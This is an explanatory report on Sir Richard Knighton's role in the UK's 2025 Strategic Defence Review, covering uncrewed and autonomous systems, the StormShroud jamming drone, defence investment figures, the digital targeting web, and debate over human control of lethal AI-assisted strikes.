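# Sir Richard Knighton and the 2025 Strategic Defence Review on AI and autonomy

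## What did the review ask for, and what was Knighton's part in it?

The Strategic Defence Review is the basis for the British government's modernisation of its armed forces. The Prime Minister, Sir Keir Starmer, commissioned it in July 2024, within two weeks of a general election. His government published it on 2 June 2025 and accepted all 62 of its recommendations. Three people from outside the Ministry of Defence led the work: Lord Robertson, a former Defence Secretary and NATO Secretary General; General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired army officer; and Dr Fiona Hill, a foreign policy specialist who had served on the staff of the US National Security Council. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton headed the Royal Air Force (RAF) while they wrote it. Since September 2025 he has headed all the armed forces, and he is responsible for carrying out much of what the review recommended.

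The reviewers had to fit their plan to a budget. Britain was then spending 2.3% of GDP on defence. The Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) says they costed their proposals against 2.5% from April 2027 and 3% in the 2030s, the latter subject to economic and fiscal conditions. Eight days after publication, Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then Chief of the Defence Staff, explained to MPs what this budget meant. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The work of the Chief of the Defence Staff* (2025), he said that the existing programme would continue, with some progress in the 2020s and the really significant progress in the 2030s. He said the new items, including AI and autonomy, tended to be "in single billions".

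The reviewers based their case for change on technology. Their opening chapter described the "greatest change in how war is fought for more than a century", and the next chapter called the change more profound than at any point in human history. They offered no measure for either claim, but their recommendations depend less on that ranking than on what they learned from Ukraine, which was that cheap weapons can damage or exhaust expensive ones and that the cycle of invention now often takes days or weeks. The ministry, by contrast, took 6.5 years on average to award a contract worth more than £20 million.

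### The recommendations on AI, drones and innovation

The reviewers made a shift towards autonomy and AI an immediate priority for the conventional forces, meaning everything outside the nuclear deterrent. They wrote that uncrewed and autonomous systems should join the force "in high numbers over the next five years". They didn't say how many, though they were more exact elsewhere.

| Recommendation | Measure | Date, sum or share |
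|---|---|---|
| 5 | Digital targeting web, a network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons | Minimum viable version in 2026, delivery in 2027 |
| 5 | Digital Warfighter group, specialists who deploy beside front-line troops | July 2026 |
| 7 | UK Defence Innovation, an organisation to find and buy commercial technology | December 2025; at least £400 million a year |
| 8 | Time limits for reaching a contract | Two years, one year or three months, by type of purchase; new system in place by March 2026 |
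| 8 | Protected spending on novel technologies | At least 10% of the equipment procurement budget each year |
| 29 | Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre | Initial operating capability by February 2026 |
| 29 | Defence AI Investment Fund | No date or sum |
| 46 | Investment in autonomous aircraft that work with crewed jets | For consideration; no date or sum |

Apart from the targeting web, the dated entries concern organisations and procedures. *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, an early analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, made the same point about the review's targets in general. A minister can therefore meet many of the deadlines by opening an office or issuing a policy, before any unit has a new drone.

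John Healey, the Defence Secretary, promised more than £1 billion for the targeting web in his foreword. The Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* gives the same figure, but its two-page summary, *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), gives "up to £1bn". The summary also includes a promise to double investment in autonomous systems during the present Parliament.

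The procurement limits allow two years to reach a first contract for major platforms designed for later modification, such as ships and aircraft, one year for successive upgrades, and three months for commercial products that the forces can put to use quickly. Equipment may still arrive long after the contract is signed. Even so, the limits are severe by the ministry's standards. Radakin told MPs that the business case alone took between 1,000 and 1,200 days for programmes in its two top categories, which is longer than the two years now allowed for the whole process up to a first contract.

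The 10% share exists to stop large platforms from squeezing out newer technology. A member of the review team, writing in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), described it as the first formal protection a defence review had given to "tomorrow's needs", and wanted younger companies to receive the money as contract revenue. According to the reviewers' notes, both the share and the time limits came from the Chancellor's Spring Statement of March 2025, so the Treasury had publicly committed to them before the review appeared in June.

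The review also set out how each service should make this shift. The Navy should move to carrier air wings that combine crewed jets with drones. The reviewers thought the Army would probably need a "20-40-40" mix: 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable systems controlled from them, such as drones that survive repeated missions, and 40% consumables. The RAF should go from an all-crewed combat fleet to a mixture of crewed, uncrewed and increasingly autonomous aircraft, with a crewed jet at its centre until AI is trusted enough to replace it.

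### Uncrewed, autonomous and integrated

The reviewers used "uncrewed" and "autonomous" side by side throughout, and their notes define neither term. An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. The two often go together, but either can exist alone. For example, a small attack drone that a soldier steers through a video headset is uncrewed but has little autonomy, while a crewed warship may carry a defensive gun that, once switched on, finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself.

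The Army's 40% for consumables includes rockets and artillery shells as well as single-use drones, so a force could meet the whole 20-40-40 ratio with remotely piloted drones and ordinary ammunition, without any autonomy. Remote control also needs people, and the reviewers saw no scope for cutting the number of regular personnel, even with a much greater emphasis on autonomy.

Their organising idea for all this equipment was the Integrated Force. Britain already had "joint" forces, in which each service largely designed, equipped and trained itself, and commanders combined them on operations. Under the new model, the Chief of the Defence Staff designs the non-nuclear forces as a single whole across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and the services deliver their parts of that design. Common data and networks connect the parts. When the services buy separately, they tend to get equipment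 that others can't use, such as a drone whose pictures the RAF can read but a frigate can't. The design is meant to keep changing, so the reviewers wanted an annual statement to the Defence Secretary on what had changed in it, and an annual evaluation of whether the model was working.

Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, put the main objection to Knighton in June 2026, in the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *SDR implementation* (2026). He said earlier governments had turned to an "alchemy" of doctrine or efficiency to get by on less money, and he feared that integration was the latest example. He pointed to large sums already spent on the forces' digital backbone with little result. Knighton denied any such intent and said the full programme needed defence spending of 3.5% of GDP. To support the integrated model, he cited Russia's failure to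 combine its air and land forces when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. That example shows how poor integration can harm an army, but it is weaker evidence that Britain can achieve good integration, which was Houghton's worry. Knighton also acknowledged that NATO organises its forces by region and domain, so a British force built as one whole must be able to switch to the alliance's structure.

### Knighton's part in the review

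Knighton was not one of the three reviewers or the six colleagues who assisted them. He is also not on the appendix's list of people who sat on the review's expert panels, but that means little because he was head of the RAF at the time. The reviewers convened the 27 panels in the autumn of 2024 to test the ministry's answers to a set of propositions about defence, and Knighton was part of the organisation being tested.

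The evidence that the military chiefs took part is general. In his foreword, Healey counted "nearly 50 meetings" between the reviewers and senior military figures and said the chiefs strongly welcomed the result. He named none of them, and he had an obvious interest in reporting their approval. Radakin was more specific, telling the House of Commons Defence Committee that all the chiefs had been involved as the review took shape, and that the service chiefs had made submissions, which the resulting review complemented. Knighton was one of those service chiefs, so he presumably made the case for the RAF, but neither the appendix nor Radakin's account records what he argued.

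Knighton commented on the review on 17 July 2025, at a conference of air and space chiefs in his last weeks as head of the RAF. In *Chief of the Air Staff speech*, Knighton (2025) said the review "played back to us much of the logic" and analysis that such conferences had discussed for several years. He added that he was pleased it set out a direction in which air forces were already travelling.

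The order of events supports Knighton's case. He says he spoke about autonomous aircraft and a mix of expensive and cheap equipment at the previous year's conference, when the review had barely begun. The RAF then delivered StormShroud, the first of its planned family of autonomous aircraft, in April 2025, before the review was published.

It is harder to establish whether these ideas came from the RAF. The reviewers may have reached them separately, since they too were studying Ukraine and had written contributions from more than 30 allies and partners. Knighton's "us" referred to an international audience of air chiefs, so his sentence was more a remark about shared professional opinion than a claim of authorship. He also had a reason to stress continuity, because the government had already named him as the next Chief of the Defence Staff and people carry out a plan more readily if they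 recognise it as their own.

The reviewers gave the chiefs some collective credit, writing that many of the recommendations came from having unlocked "the rigour and creativity in today's Defence leaders". But they also wrote that, although the forces had begun to change, progress had "not been fast or radical enough" and amounted to small experiments and a few valuable purchases. Even if the RAF did supply the direction, the reviewers thought the armed forces as a whole had been too slow to follow it.

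Knighton himself singled out the Integrated Force as the new idea in the review, telling the House of Lords committee that it was "the big idea that the authors had". He may have been generous because Robertson was chairing, but the remark fits the rest of the evidence. Air chiefs had been discussing drones and autonomy for years, whereas designing all the services from the top changed their own independence.

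### From the RAF to command of all the forces

Knighton is an engineer by training, not a pilot, and several of his senior posts concerned what the forces should buy. At a hearing on equipment purchases, he introduced himself to MPs as Deputy Chief of Defence Staff for military capability (House of Commons Defence Committee, *HCDC inquiry General Electric at Rugby fleet solid support ships procurement extracts*). By February 2023, when he gave evidence for the committee's *Work of the Chief of the Air Staff* (2023), he was the RAF's Deputy Commander for Capability and People, and he became Chief of the Air Staff that June.

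In 2026 Knighton was asked where conventional forces might yield savings for newer technology. He replied that money already spent on equipment was gone, but that there was a choice about when to make future purchases, particularly from a production line that would stay open. He did not expect huge savings, because he thought the conventional force had already shrunk to the point where new technology should add to it. His background as a planner helps to explain why he treats autonomy as a question of what mix of equipment to buy and in what order, and says little about replacing conventional forces wholesale.

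Knighton succeeded Radakin on 2 September 2025. The commentator Eliot Wilson, in *Can Richard Knighton revamp Britain's armed forces?*, had already described him as the government's reported choice to implement the review. In *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton takes over* (2025), the Ministry of Defence said that Radakin had played a key role in the review and that Knighton would play a critical role in delivering it.

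Since April 2025, the Chief of the Defence Staff has commanded the heads of the Navy, Army and RAF, which earlier holders of the post did not. The change was part of Defence Reform, a reorganisation that the government began separately from the review and the reviewers endorsed. Radakin had the new authority for his last five months, and Knighton is the first to start the job with it. Knighton also leads the Military Strategic Headquarters, which designs the force and plans for war. Radakin had told MPs that the purpose was to give an integrated force the "controlling mind" it needs, which a group of chiefs competing for resources cannot provide.

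The budget now also passes through the Chief of the Defence Staff to the four military commands, so Knighton can favour one service's project over another's. He still cannot buy equipment on his own authority. The National Armaments Director, whose civilian post was created in the same reorganisation, is in charge of procurement. The ministry's most senior civil servant answers for its accounts, and ministers decide the total budget. Knighton can therefore set the military priority for AI and autonomy and describe the problem, but he depends on others for contracts and money. In June 2026, two weeks before the government published its overdue Defence Investment Plan, he told the Lords committee that the budget and the plan still did not match. He said he could not really use his new budget power until they did.

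## What does Knighton want drones and autonomous aircraft to do?

Knighton wants cheap uncrewed systems to work beside crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles, making the crewed platforms harder to destroy and more dangerous to an enemy. He does not expect uncrewed systems to replace the crewed force. He calls the combination a "high-low mix", meaning a few expensive, advanced platforms with many cheaper and often uncrewed ones. He held this view before the review was published and has since extended it from the RAF's fighters to all the services.

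### The high-low mix

In a lecture at RUSI in November 2024, published by the RAF as *CAS Lord Trenchard Memorial Speech* (2024), Knighton said that the RAF had faced little serious opposition in the air during his career and would now have to fight for control of the air. It would rely on seven squadrons of Typhoons and two, rising to three, of F-35s until a new fighter arrived from the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which Britain shares with Italy and Japan. He argued that even F-35s and the GCAP fighter together would need help from autonomous collaborative platforms, the RAF's name for uncrewed aircraft that work with crewed ones. He thought this mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft was the most cost-effective way to get enough aircraft into a fight.

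Knighton also said in the lecture that he had put three operational priorities to the reviewers: control of the air, command and control, and air and missile defence. He discussed the uncrewed aircraft under the first, and said it was the "last safe moment" to commit to them if Britain wanted to keep a lead. He said this publicly while the reviewers were still at work.

Knighton thinks the number of aircraft matters because air forces lose them in combat. In July 2025 he reminded an audience of air chiefs of a Tom Clancy novel in which NATO loses more than a dozen of its most advanced aircraft on one mission against Soviet air defences. He said Western air forces had enough aircraft to cope with such losses in the 1980s, and implied that they no longer do.

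The RAF gives a further reason in its *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*. Each improvement to a crewed jet's sensors and defences makes the jet slower to buy and harder to risk. If the RAF puts some of that equipment on a separate aircraft, at perhaps a tenth of the cost, a commander can accept losing it. The strategy sorts these platforms into three tiers. Disposable ones fly one or very few missions. "Attritable" ones should come back, but the RAF can accept losses. Survivable ones are valuable enough that losing them would change how the RAF fights, so not every autonomous platform is cheap.

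By December 2025 Knighton was applying the idea to the whole force. In *Chief of the Defence Staff speech*, Knighton (2025) defined the high-low mix as high-end platforms "augmented by cheaper autonomous systems", which are also quicker to scale up and easier to adapt. He linked it to the Navy's Atlantic Bastion concept and the Army's promised increases in lethality. Six months later he told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that autonomous systems would help the Navy's new frigates with surveillance and might carry weapons ahead of the ship.

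### StormShroud

StormShroud, the RAF's first autonomous collaborative platform, carries a radar jammer and no weapon. It combines a Tekever AR3 drone, a type that Ukraine has used in the war, with Leonardo's BriteStorm jamming equipment, according to the RAF's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power*.

An air defence network finds aircraft by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies to bury the echoes in noise or create false ones. The missile crews then struggle to locate an approaching Typhoon or F-35B, which gives the jet more time to reach its target or escape. An echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance to the aircraft because the pulse travels out and back, while a jammer's signal travels one way and weakens with the square. A small jammer close to the radar can therefore be as effective as a much more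 powerful one farther away, but a pilot is most likely to die close to the radar. Air Vice-Marshal James Beck, the RAF's director of capability, said in RUSI's *Lord Trenchard Memorial Speech* (2025) that StormShroud can jam from outside or inside the defended area. He named range as the most important thing to improve.

The drone still needs people to operate it. 216 Squadron does this with small teams trained for high-threat areas, and the RAF Regiment supports them. Part-time members of the Royal Auxiliary Air Force help launch and recover the aircraft and coordinate with the jet squadrons.

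The RAF bought StormShroud as an urgent requirement and received it a year after endorsing the requirement. It used an existing airframe and accepted a lighter assurance process than usual. In his 2024 lecture, Knighton had already said that wartime speed would mean less testing and "lower standards of assured performance and quality". Lower standards are easier to accept when nobody is aboard, although a jammer that fails can still endanger the pilot who relies on it.

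In the same lecture he promised a useful platform in service before the end of the financial year, in March 2025. He later said it was delivered in April, and the RAF announced its entry into operational service in early May. These two dates are compatible because a squadron receives an aircraft before the RAF declares it in service. Both fall after the deadline, though a delay of a few weeks is small for a military programme.

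StormShroud's category includes the word "autonomous", but the RAF's announcement described the airframe, the jammer and the crews without saying how much the aircraft does by itself. The RAF's strategy describes remote operators each supervising a growing number of aircraft, and notes in a footnote that autonomy is not yet developed enough to remove people from the whole system. StormShroud is good evidence that the RAF can buy a supporting drone quickly, but it gives outsiders much less information about the RAF's progress with autonomy.

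### The evidence from Ukraine and from trials

Knighton uses Ukraine to argue for a mix of cheap drones and expensive weapons. He told the Lords that drones built from commercial technology give armies precision cheaply and in large numbers. He also pointed out that President Zelensky, visiting Britain shortly before the hearing, was still talking about supplies of Storm Shadow, an expensive cruise missile. Knighton said it flies farther than drones and has special capabilities. Storm Shadow does outrange the small drones used at the front, but Ukraine has also struck deep inside Russia with long-range drones, so range alone is a weak argument for the missile.

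Knighton does not regard the war in Ukraine as a model for British forces. He described it to the air chiefs as a 19th-century war fought with 20th-century tactics and 21st-century weapons. He thinks the war looks as it does because neither side controls the air. His example was Russian glide bombs, which Ukraine can't simply shield itself against and has to stop by striking the aircraft that launch them. This is a reasonable case for keeping combat aircraft, but it depends on the RAF and its allies winning control of the air. If they failed, they could end up in a war much like Ukraine's and need cheap drones more than the high-low mix allows for.

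Any advantage from drones may also be brief. In December 2025 Knighton said he and General Syrskyi, the head of Ukraine's armed forces, had discussed how Ukraine's lead in using drones was narrowing as Russia learned. That favours buying designs that engineers can change quickly rather than a large stock of one model.

Knighton's most direct evidence for combining crewed and uncrewed aircraft comes from NATO. He told the Lords that experiments by the alliance's transformation command had compared an attack helicopter flying with drones, the helicopter alone and the drones alone, and that the combination improved mission success "quite dramatically". He gave no figures and did not say how many trials there were, what the missions involved or whether they were flown or simulated. NATO does not appear to have published the results. The most important omission is cost, because a helicopter with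 drones is a larger force than either part and one would expect it to do better. A more useful comparison for a buyer would be with an extra helicopter, or a much bigger group of drones, for the same money.

In the June 2026 *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Knighton (2026) described two British uses of AI. In Project Recap, the RAF gathers data from its front-line combat aircraft in one place and searches it for anomalies with AI models, some of them from financial technology. The purpose is to help the aircraft survive and defeat sophisticated threats, so Recap applies AI to the expensive half of the mix. The Navy is using its experimental vessel XV Patrick Blackett to test AI that combines sensor data so that uncrewed vessels can navigate and make decisions without human input. Knighton called this the foundation of a navy that mixes crewed and uncrewed ships. He gave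 no results for either project and acknowledged that such uses "remain small scale" and are partly experimental.

### Savings and spending

If drones add to the crewed force, the money for them must come from elsewhere. Knighton told the Lords not to expect "huge savings" from conventional forces, giving the example of the Navy, whose number of major warships had already fallen. When Baroness Blackstone asked whether there might be at least some savings, he said "Potentially, yes" and left the details to the Defence Secretary.

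Two weeks later the government published its answer. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allots over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, out of £298 billion for defence as a whole. These are some of the main items:

| Programme | Sum over four years | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid fleet | At least £1.3bn | Uncrewed missile, radar and underwater vessels, and a new class of warship to work with them |
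| Autonomous minehunting | £1.1bn | The next phase of a joint programme with France |
| Land lethality pipeline | £400m | Inexpensive, expendable systems for the Army, commandos and special forces |
| Project Corvus | £310m | Long-range surveillance, including a successor to the Watchkeeper drone |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | £300m | Autonomous jets to fly with crewed fighters |
| Project Nyx | £220m | Up to 24 armed drones to operate alongside Apache helicopters and other equipment |
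| One-way attack drones | At least £210m | Low-cost, long-range munitions |

More than half of the itemised money goes to maritime projects. Spending on aircraft strongly favours crewed ones. GCAP receives £8.6 billion, Typhoon £5.4 billion and the F-35 £2.2 billion, together 54 times the sum for collaborative combat aircraft. The comparison is rough, because the collaborative aircraft will also draw on technology from GCAP, but it shows that the government is paying for crewed aircraft first. Not all the drones are cheap. Project Nyx works out at about £9 million or more per aircraft, including development.

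The £300 million should fund a demonstrator that flies by 2030. The RAF's strategy had set a more ambitious aim for that year, that autonomous platforms would routinely operate beside crewed ones as an integral part of the force. StormShroud contributes to that aim, but an autonomous jet that exists only as a demonstrator will not. Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* reports that the government cancelled Project Mosquito, an earlier British demonstrator for a drone "wingman", in 2022. Australia's equivalent, the MQ-28, had made more than 100 test flights by October 2025, according to Beck.

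The plan also replaces some crewed aircraft. The Army will begin retiring its Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters early, from 2027. The government says projects Nyx and Corvus, along with new crewed helicopters, will help offset the loss. Knighton had told the Lords to expect some changes of this kind, because the review envisaged retiring equipment where forces could do the job in a more modern way. His rule that drones add to crewed forces therefore fits the fighters and frigates better than it fits the force as a whole.

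### Should Britain go further?

Supporters of a bigger shift towards drones point to cost. The defence website Wavell Room (2024) examined a Ukrainian drone attack on one of Russia's most advanced fighters. It estimated that the attack cost about 0.15% to 0.23% of the value of the damage, based on the price of a comparable British drone because the type used was unknown. Russia lost about 5% of its front-line fleet of that aircraft. Wavell Room concluded that the economics of many high-end systems, including Western ones, "no longer work".

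That is strong evidence that a small fleet of costly jets is fragile, and Knighton's mix only partly solves the problem. StormShroud can protect a Typhoon on its way to a target, but not one parked at its base. Still, a drone that can destroy a fighter cannot necessarily do a fighter's work. One cheap, successful attack does not justify replacing crewed jets without evidence that uncrewed aircraft can find and strike defended targets at long range while an enemy jams their communications.

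Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, makes the opposite criticism of the review in an article for The Conversation, republished by Caithness Business as *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare* (2025). He accepts that remote systems and AI-processed data matter, but argues that the reviewers greatly exaggerated autonomy, which is still rare in combat, and overlooked the most obvious lesson from Ukraine, that war requires large numbers of troops. He puts Ukraine's front-line combat forces at about 300,000 and Russia's at about 400,000, compared with 136,000 regulars in all the British services.

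Knighton's position is closer to King's than the review's language might suggest. He wants to keep the conventional force and add to it, and StormShroud's launch teams support King's point that drones need people. But the "mass" Knighton expects from the high-low mix consists of machines. He told the Lords that he looks to the reserves for people, and that the forces plan to practise calling up former regulars in a 2027 exercise. King doubts that larger reserves will be remotely enough. More drones would not settle that disagreement, because it concerns how many soldiers Britain could send into a long war and how many casualties it could replace.

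Knighton's successor at the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Harv Smyth, has kept the mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft but described it differently. Setting out Smyth's priorities in October 2025, Beck said the RAF had joined the Navy in adopting the mantra "uncrewed where we can, crewed where we must". Taken literally, this means using uncrewed aircraft unless a pilot is necessary, whereas Knighton starts with crewed aircraft and adds uncrewed ones. In practice, Beck described much the same force as Knighton. GCAP would stay crewed because the RAF's analysis favoured it, and because engineers can automate an aircraft designed for a pilot more easily than they can add a cockpit to one designed without. It would direct cheaper uncrewed aircraft from a safer distance while they faced the greatest risks. The June 2026 plan keeps crewed aircraft at the heart of the RAF, though it describes their primacy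 as "fundamentally challenged". The plan states government policy, so it is only indirect evidence of Smyth's own view in late 2026.

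## What is the digital targeting web, and who decides when it is used?

The digital targeting web that the review called for would let one British service strike a target that another has found. When the Ministry of Defence announced it in May 2025, UK Defence Journal gave the example of a naval or space-based sensor detecting a threat that an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then neutralises. A defence official described the web to the publisher Janes as a secure, cloud-based data system managed by AI.

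Noah Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (RUSI, November 2026) calls the web an initiative rather than a programme because the ministry never meant it to deliver a single product. Sylvia writes that the web also has a second purpose, arguably as important as the first, which is to organise the ministry's digital systems around one practical use.

### From sensor to strike

The ministry has not yet published the web's reference architecture, the common technical design that Sylvia wants it to release, but official descriptions and ordinary targeting practice give a fair idea of how the web should work. Suppose an enemy has driven a mobile air defence launcher into a wood near the coast, where it threatens NATO aircraft.

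A satellite photographs the wood, and a British frigate picks up a burst from the launcher's radar. AI is first used when image-recognition software compares the new photograph with older ones and flags a vehicle that was not there yesterday, so analysts can examine a few pictures instead of thousands. The software may also flag a lorry or an inflatable decoy.

Software then checks whether the two reports concern the same object. The frigate supplies a direction and a type of radar, while the satellite supplies a position and a shape. If these are consistent, the software merges the reports into one entry and estimates how likely the identification is to be right. Two independent reports justify much more confidence than one. But if both rely on the same old database entry, the second adds no evidence, and software that counts the entry twice will overestimate that likelihood. Some of this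 data is secret, so the web will use a Defence-wide Secret Cloud. It also needs gateways that let information cross between security classifications "at machine speed", as Rear Admiral Paul Stroude put it in UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year*.

Next, the software ranks the launcher against other possible targets, using priorities that commanders have set. AI might predict how soon the launcher will move. The ranking affects the outcome before anyone makes a decision, because busy people start at the top of the list.

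An officer with the authority to order a strike now has to decide whether to go ahead. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. AI can assemble the evidence and estimate how many people are nearby, but the officer has to judge whether the harm would be excessive, usually with a lawyer's advice.

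Finally, software compares the available weapons. If an F-35 is twenty minutes away and an Army rocket is four minutes away, the software recommends the rocket and sends the order once the officer approves. Sensors then take new pictures of the target, which AI can compare with the earlier ones to assess whether the strike worked.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated guide from a group that records civilian casualties, divides a fictional strike into six similar stages. It warns that faulty sensors and mislabelled data can make the software unreliable. An early mistake is particularly dangerous because later stages can make it look more certain. By the time the officer sees the launcher, it is a ranked target with a recommended weapon.

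### NEXUS, Asgard and the state of the web

Parts of this system already exist within individual services. NEXUS is the RAF's combat cloud, a shared store of data and software for controlling operations. Knighton told air chiefs in July 2025 that it would form part of the web. The UK government's investment plan describes it as an AI-assisted decision-making system for air and missile defence. In the example, NEXUS could show the launcher to the people directing the F-35.

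Project Asgard is the Army's part of the web, and could pass a target to a rocket battery. It connects sensors to artillery, tanks, rockets and soldiers, according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. A reporter who saw the prototype, cited in the group's earlier *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, described AI-powered fire-control software and "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools". Knighton says Asgard also uses AI agents and large language models, and that soldiers in Estonia are developing it. The government had spent more than £100 million on it by June 2026 and plans to spend £370 million over four years.

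Joining these systems across the services is harder than building each one. In August 2026, RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* described connecting any sensor to any weapon as still "more a guiding vision than an operational reality".

The review set deadlines of 2026 for a minimum viable product, the simplest version that people can use and improve, and 2027 for delivery. In March 2026 Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, director of the forces' Integrated Warfare Centre, said that the first version had been tested in Norway with the UK Commando Force and that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reports his remarks and adds that the Army used the web in an Asgard exercise in May. In June Knighton told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that he was "very confident" of meeting the 2026 deadline.

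Sylvia judged in November that the web had strong foundations but that gaps remained in putting it into practice, and still described the 2026 version as a commitment. Sylvia recommended giving the web's leaders more authority and resources, dealing with shortages of digital skills, and testing the connections in exercises of realistic size. Such exercises matter because a network that works for one commando unit may fail when thousands of users share it and an enemy is jamming it.

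Even if the ministry meets the 2027 deadline, the web will not be complete. The investment plan schedules "full operating capability" for 2030 to 2035, when the government expects to spend at least £17 billion on the web and the digital backbone (the networks and computing that support it). RUSI's earlier commentary *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* criticised a "dearth of outcome metrics". Without such metrics, the ministry can call a modest software improvement a minimum product, and outsiders have little basis for disagreeing.

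The cost of the web has risen, but probably by less than some reports suggest. The ministry first promised more than £1 billion. Rozouvan calls the £1.8 billion in the June 2026 plan "additional", but the plan's spending table simply lists £1.8 billion for the web over four years, beside £5.5 billion for the backbone. The plan does identify extra money elsewhere, describing £310 million of the £450 million total for Project Corvus, the surveillance programme, as "additional". The £1.8 billion is therefore probably the whole four-year budget, and adding it to the original sum would count money twice. If so, the increase is at most about £800 million. The government describes all the plan's figures as indicative.

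### Knighton's case for speed

Knighton argues that the side that makes faster and better decisions will win. At London Tech Week in June 2026, he based this argument on the work of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a repeated loop of observing (collecting information), orienting (making sense of it), deciding and acting. A commander who goes round the loop faster changes the situation before the enemy has understood it, so the enemy keeps responding to events that have already passed.

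In the launcher example, the sensors observe, the fusion software helps to orient, the officer decides and the rocket acts. AI helps most with the first two steps. Knighton said that commanders' usual problem is now too much information, and that AI can process satellite images, intercepted signals and battlefield reports at a scale no human headquarters could match. Similar thinking influenced the review. The team member who wrote for Chatham House called it "tempo dominance", the idea that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins.

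Knighton presented Boyd as interested in more than speed. Boyd studied smaller forces that had beaten larger ones and found that they used deception and attacked weak points. An army that goes round the loop quickly but misunderstands the situation just makes its mistakes sooner. Knighton's phrase was "faster, better decisions", but the speed of a decision is much easier to measure than its quality.

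Knighton's main historical example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine moved and hid its air defences in the days before the attack, which helped deny Russia control of the air. He suggested that with an AI tool like the one the United States used in Iran, Russia might have found and destroyed those defences and changed the course of the war.

Russia would first have needed recent data. AI can search images and signals quickly, but it can't find a launcher that no sensor has detected since it moved. Russian forces would then have had to strike the launcher before it moved again. Knighton's account from July 2025 gives good reason to doubt that they could, because it describes problems that a better list of targets would not have fixed. He told the air chiefs that Russia's services had acted in separate "stovepipes" and commonly attacked or jammed their own side. He also said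 that Russia treated air power mainly as support for the army and had long struggled to use it for larger purposes.

Knighton said that hiding the air defences was only one reason for Russia's failure, and that Russia "may have had the chance" to destroy them. This cautious claim is plausible, since even a badly coordinated force would have hit more launchers if it had known where they were, but it doesn't show that AI would have changed the war. In his 2025 speech, he made a better argument for the web, that finding a target and striking it have to be parts of one system. He also warned in the speech that command "is about more than the network" and depends on commanders, their decisions and their training.

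### Lord Houghton's challenge

Lord Houghton's doubts about the Integrated Force were technological as well as financial. In the June 2026 hearing, he asked Knighton whether Britain risked "again submitting to a delusion". He pointed out that the force depended on sophisticated digital links, that Britain invested relatively little in research, and that "our enemy has a vote". An opponent will jam the links, attack the networks and plant decoys, so he doubted that Britain could count on a permanent technological advantage.

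Knighton disputed the charge that large sums had achieved little. He said the ministry's recently retired digital chief had in many respects transformed its position, but accepted that there was more to do for operations. He called the web essential and was not sure he would be confident of winning a future war without it. The investment plan says the web should work while an enemy tries to disrupt its networks and signals, but Knighton did not explain how it would do so.

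Knighton's only numerical evidence was that the "target management capacity" of the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which commands British operations overseas, had increased by 900%, to ten times its original level. He was repeating what the air vice-marshal in charge of the web had told him, and he did not define the measure or give a starting number. It could mean targets on file, targets processed in a day or targets ready to strike. The committee published the transcript before he or its members had a chance to correct it.

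Even if the figure is right, it only partly answers Houghton's question. Knighton said the gain came from applying existing tools to data the forces already had. This is encouraging because it suggests cheap improvements are available, but it is little evidence that the expensive connections between services will work. The gain was also in managing targets in a headquarters, with no enemy trying to disrupt the process.

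RUSI researchers have warned against relying on this kind of number. According to UK Defence Journal, they wrote that a goal of a certain number of targets in a given time can increase lethality but "risks excising the human perceptions, judgements, reactions and ingenuity" that winning a war requires. They also found that people within British defence disagreed about how much the web changes. Many policymakers saw it as essentially the network-based warfare that Britain has pursued for more than two decades.

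### Human accountability and human control

At London Tech Week, Knighton said the armed forces would "not compromise" on responsible use of AI and would always ensure clear human accountability for any decision to apply lethal force, within the correct legal and policy framework. He also promised "context appropriate human involvement in the development of all AI enabled systems".

That promise concerns development and does not require a person to approve each strike. The forces could name an accountable person under several degrees of control. An officer could examine and approve every target, or an operator could watch a system that attacks unless told to stop. A commander could also choose an area, a period and a type of target, then let the weapons find and strike whatever matches, in which case nobody would have looked at the particular target before the weapon hit it.

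A flexible rule is useful when a ship is defending itself against several incoming missiles and may have no time for a person to approve each shot. It is less clear how far that exception extends. Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* reports that Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing humans from targeting decisions. The article traces the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" to a 2022 policy document and notes that "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. Knighton has not publicly said which contexts would justify which degree of control.

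Sylvia, quoted in RUSI's *AI and the speed of war*, sees the main change as faster processes around human decisions rather than the replacement of the people who make them. The time from gathering intelligence to ordering a strike has fallen by "orders of magnitude" in a decade. Fully autonomous killing is therefore a less immediate concern than some critics fear, but the acceleration puts pressure on the human decision. If a strike takes 90 minutes, ten of them for the decision, and software cuts the other 80 to five, the decision then takes up two-thirds of the total. A commander who wants more speed will try to shorten it next.

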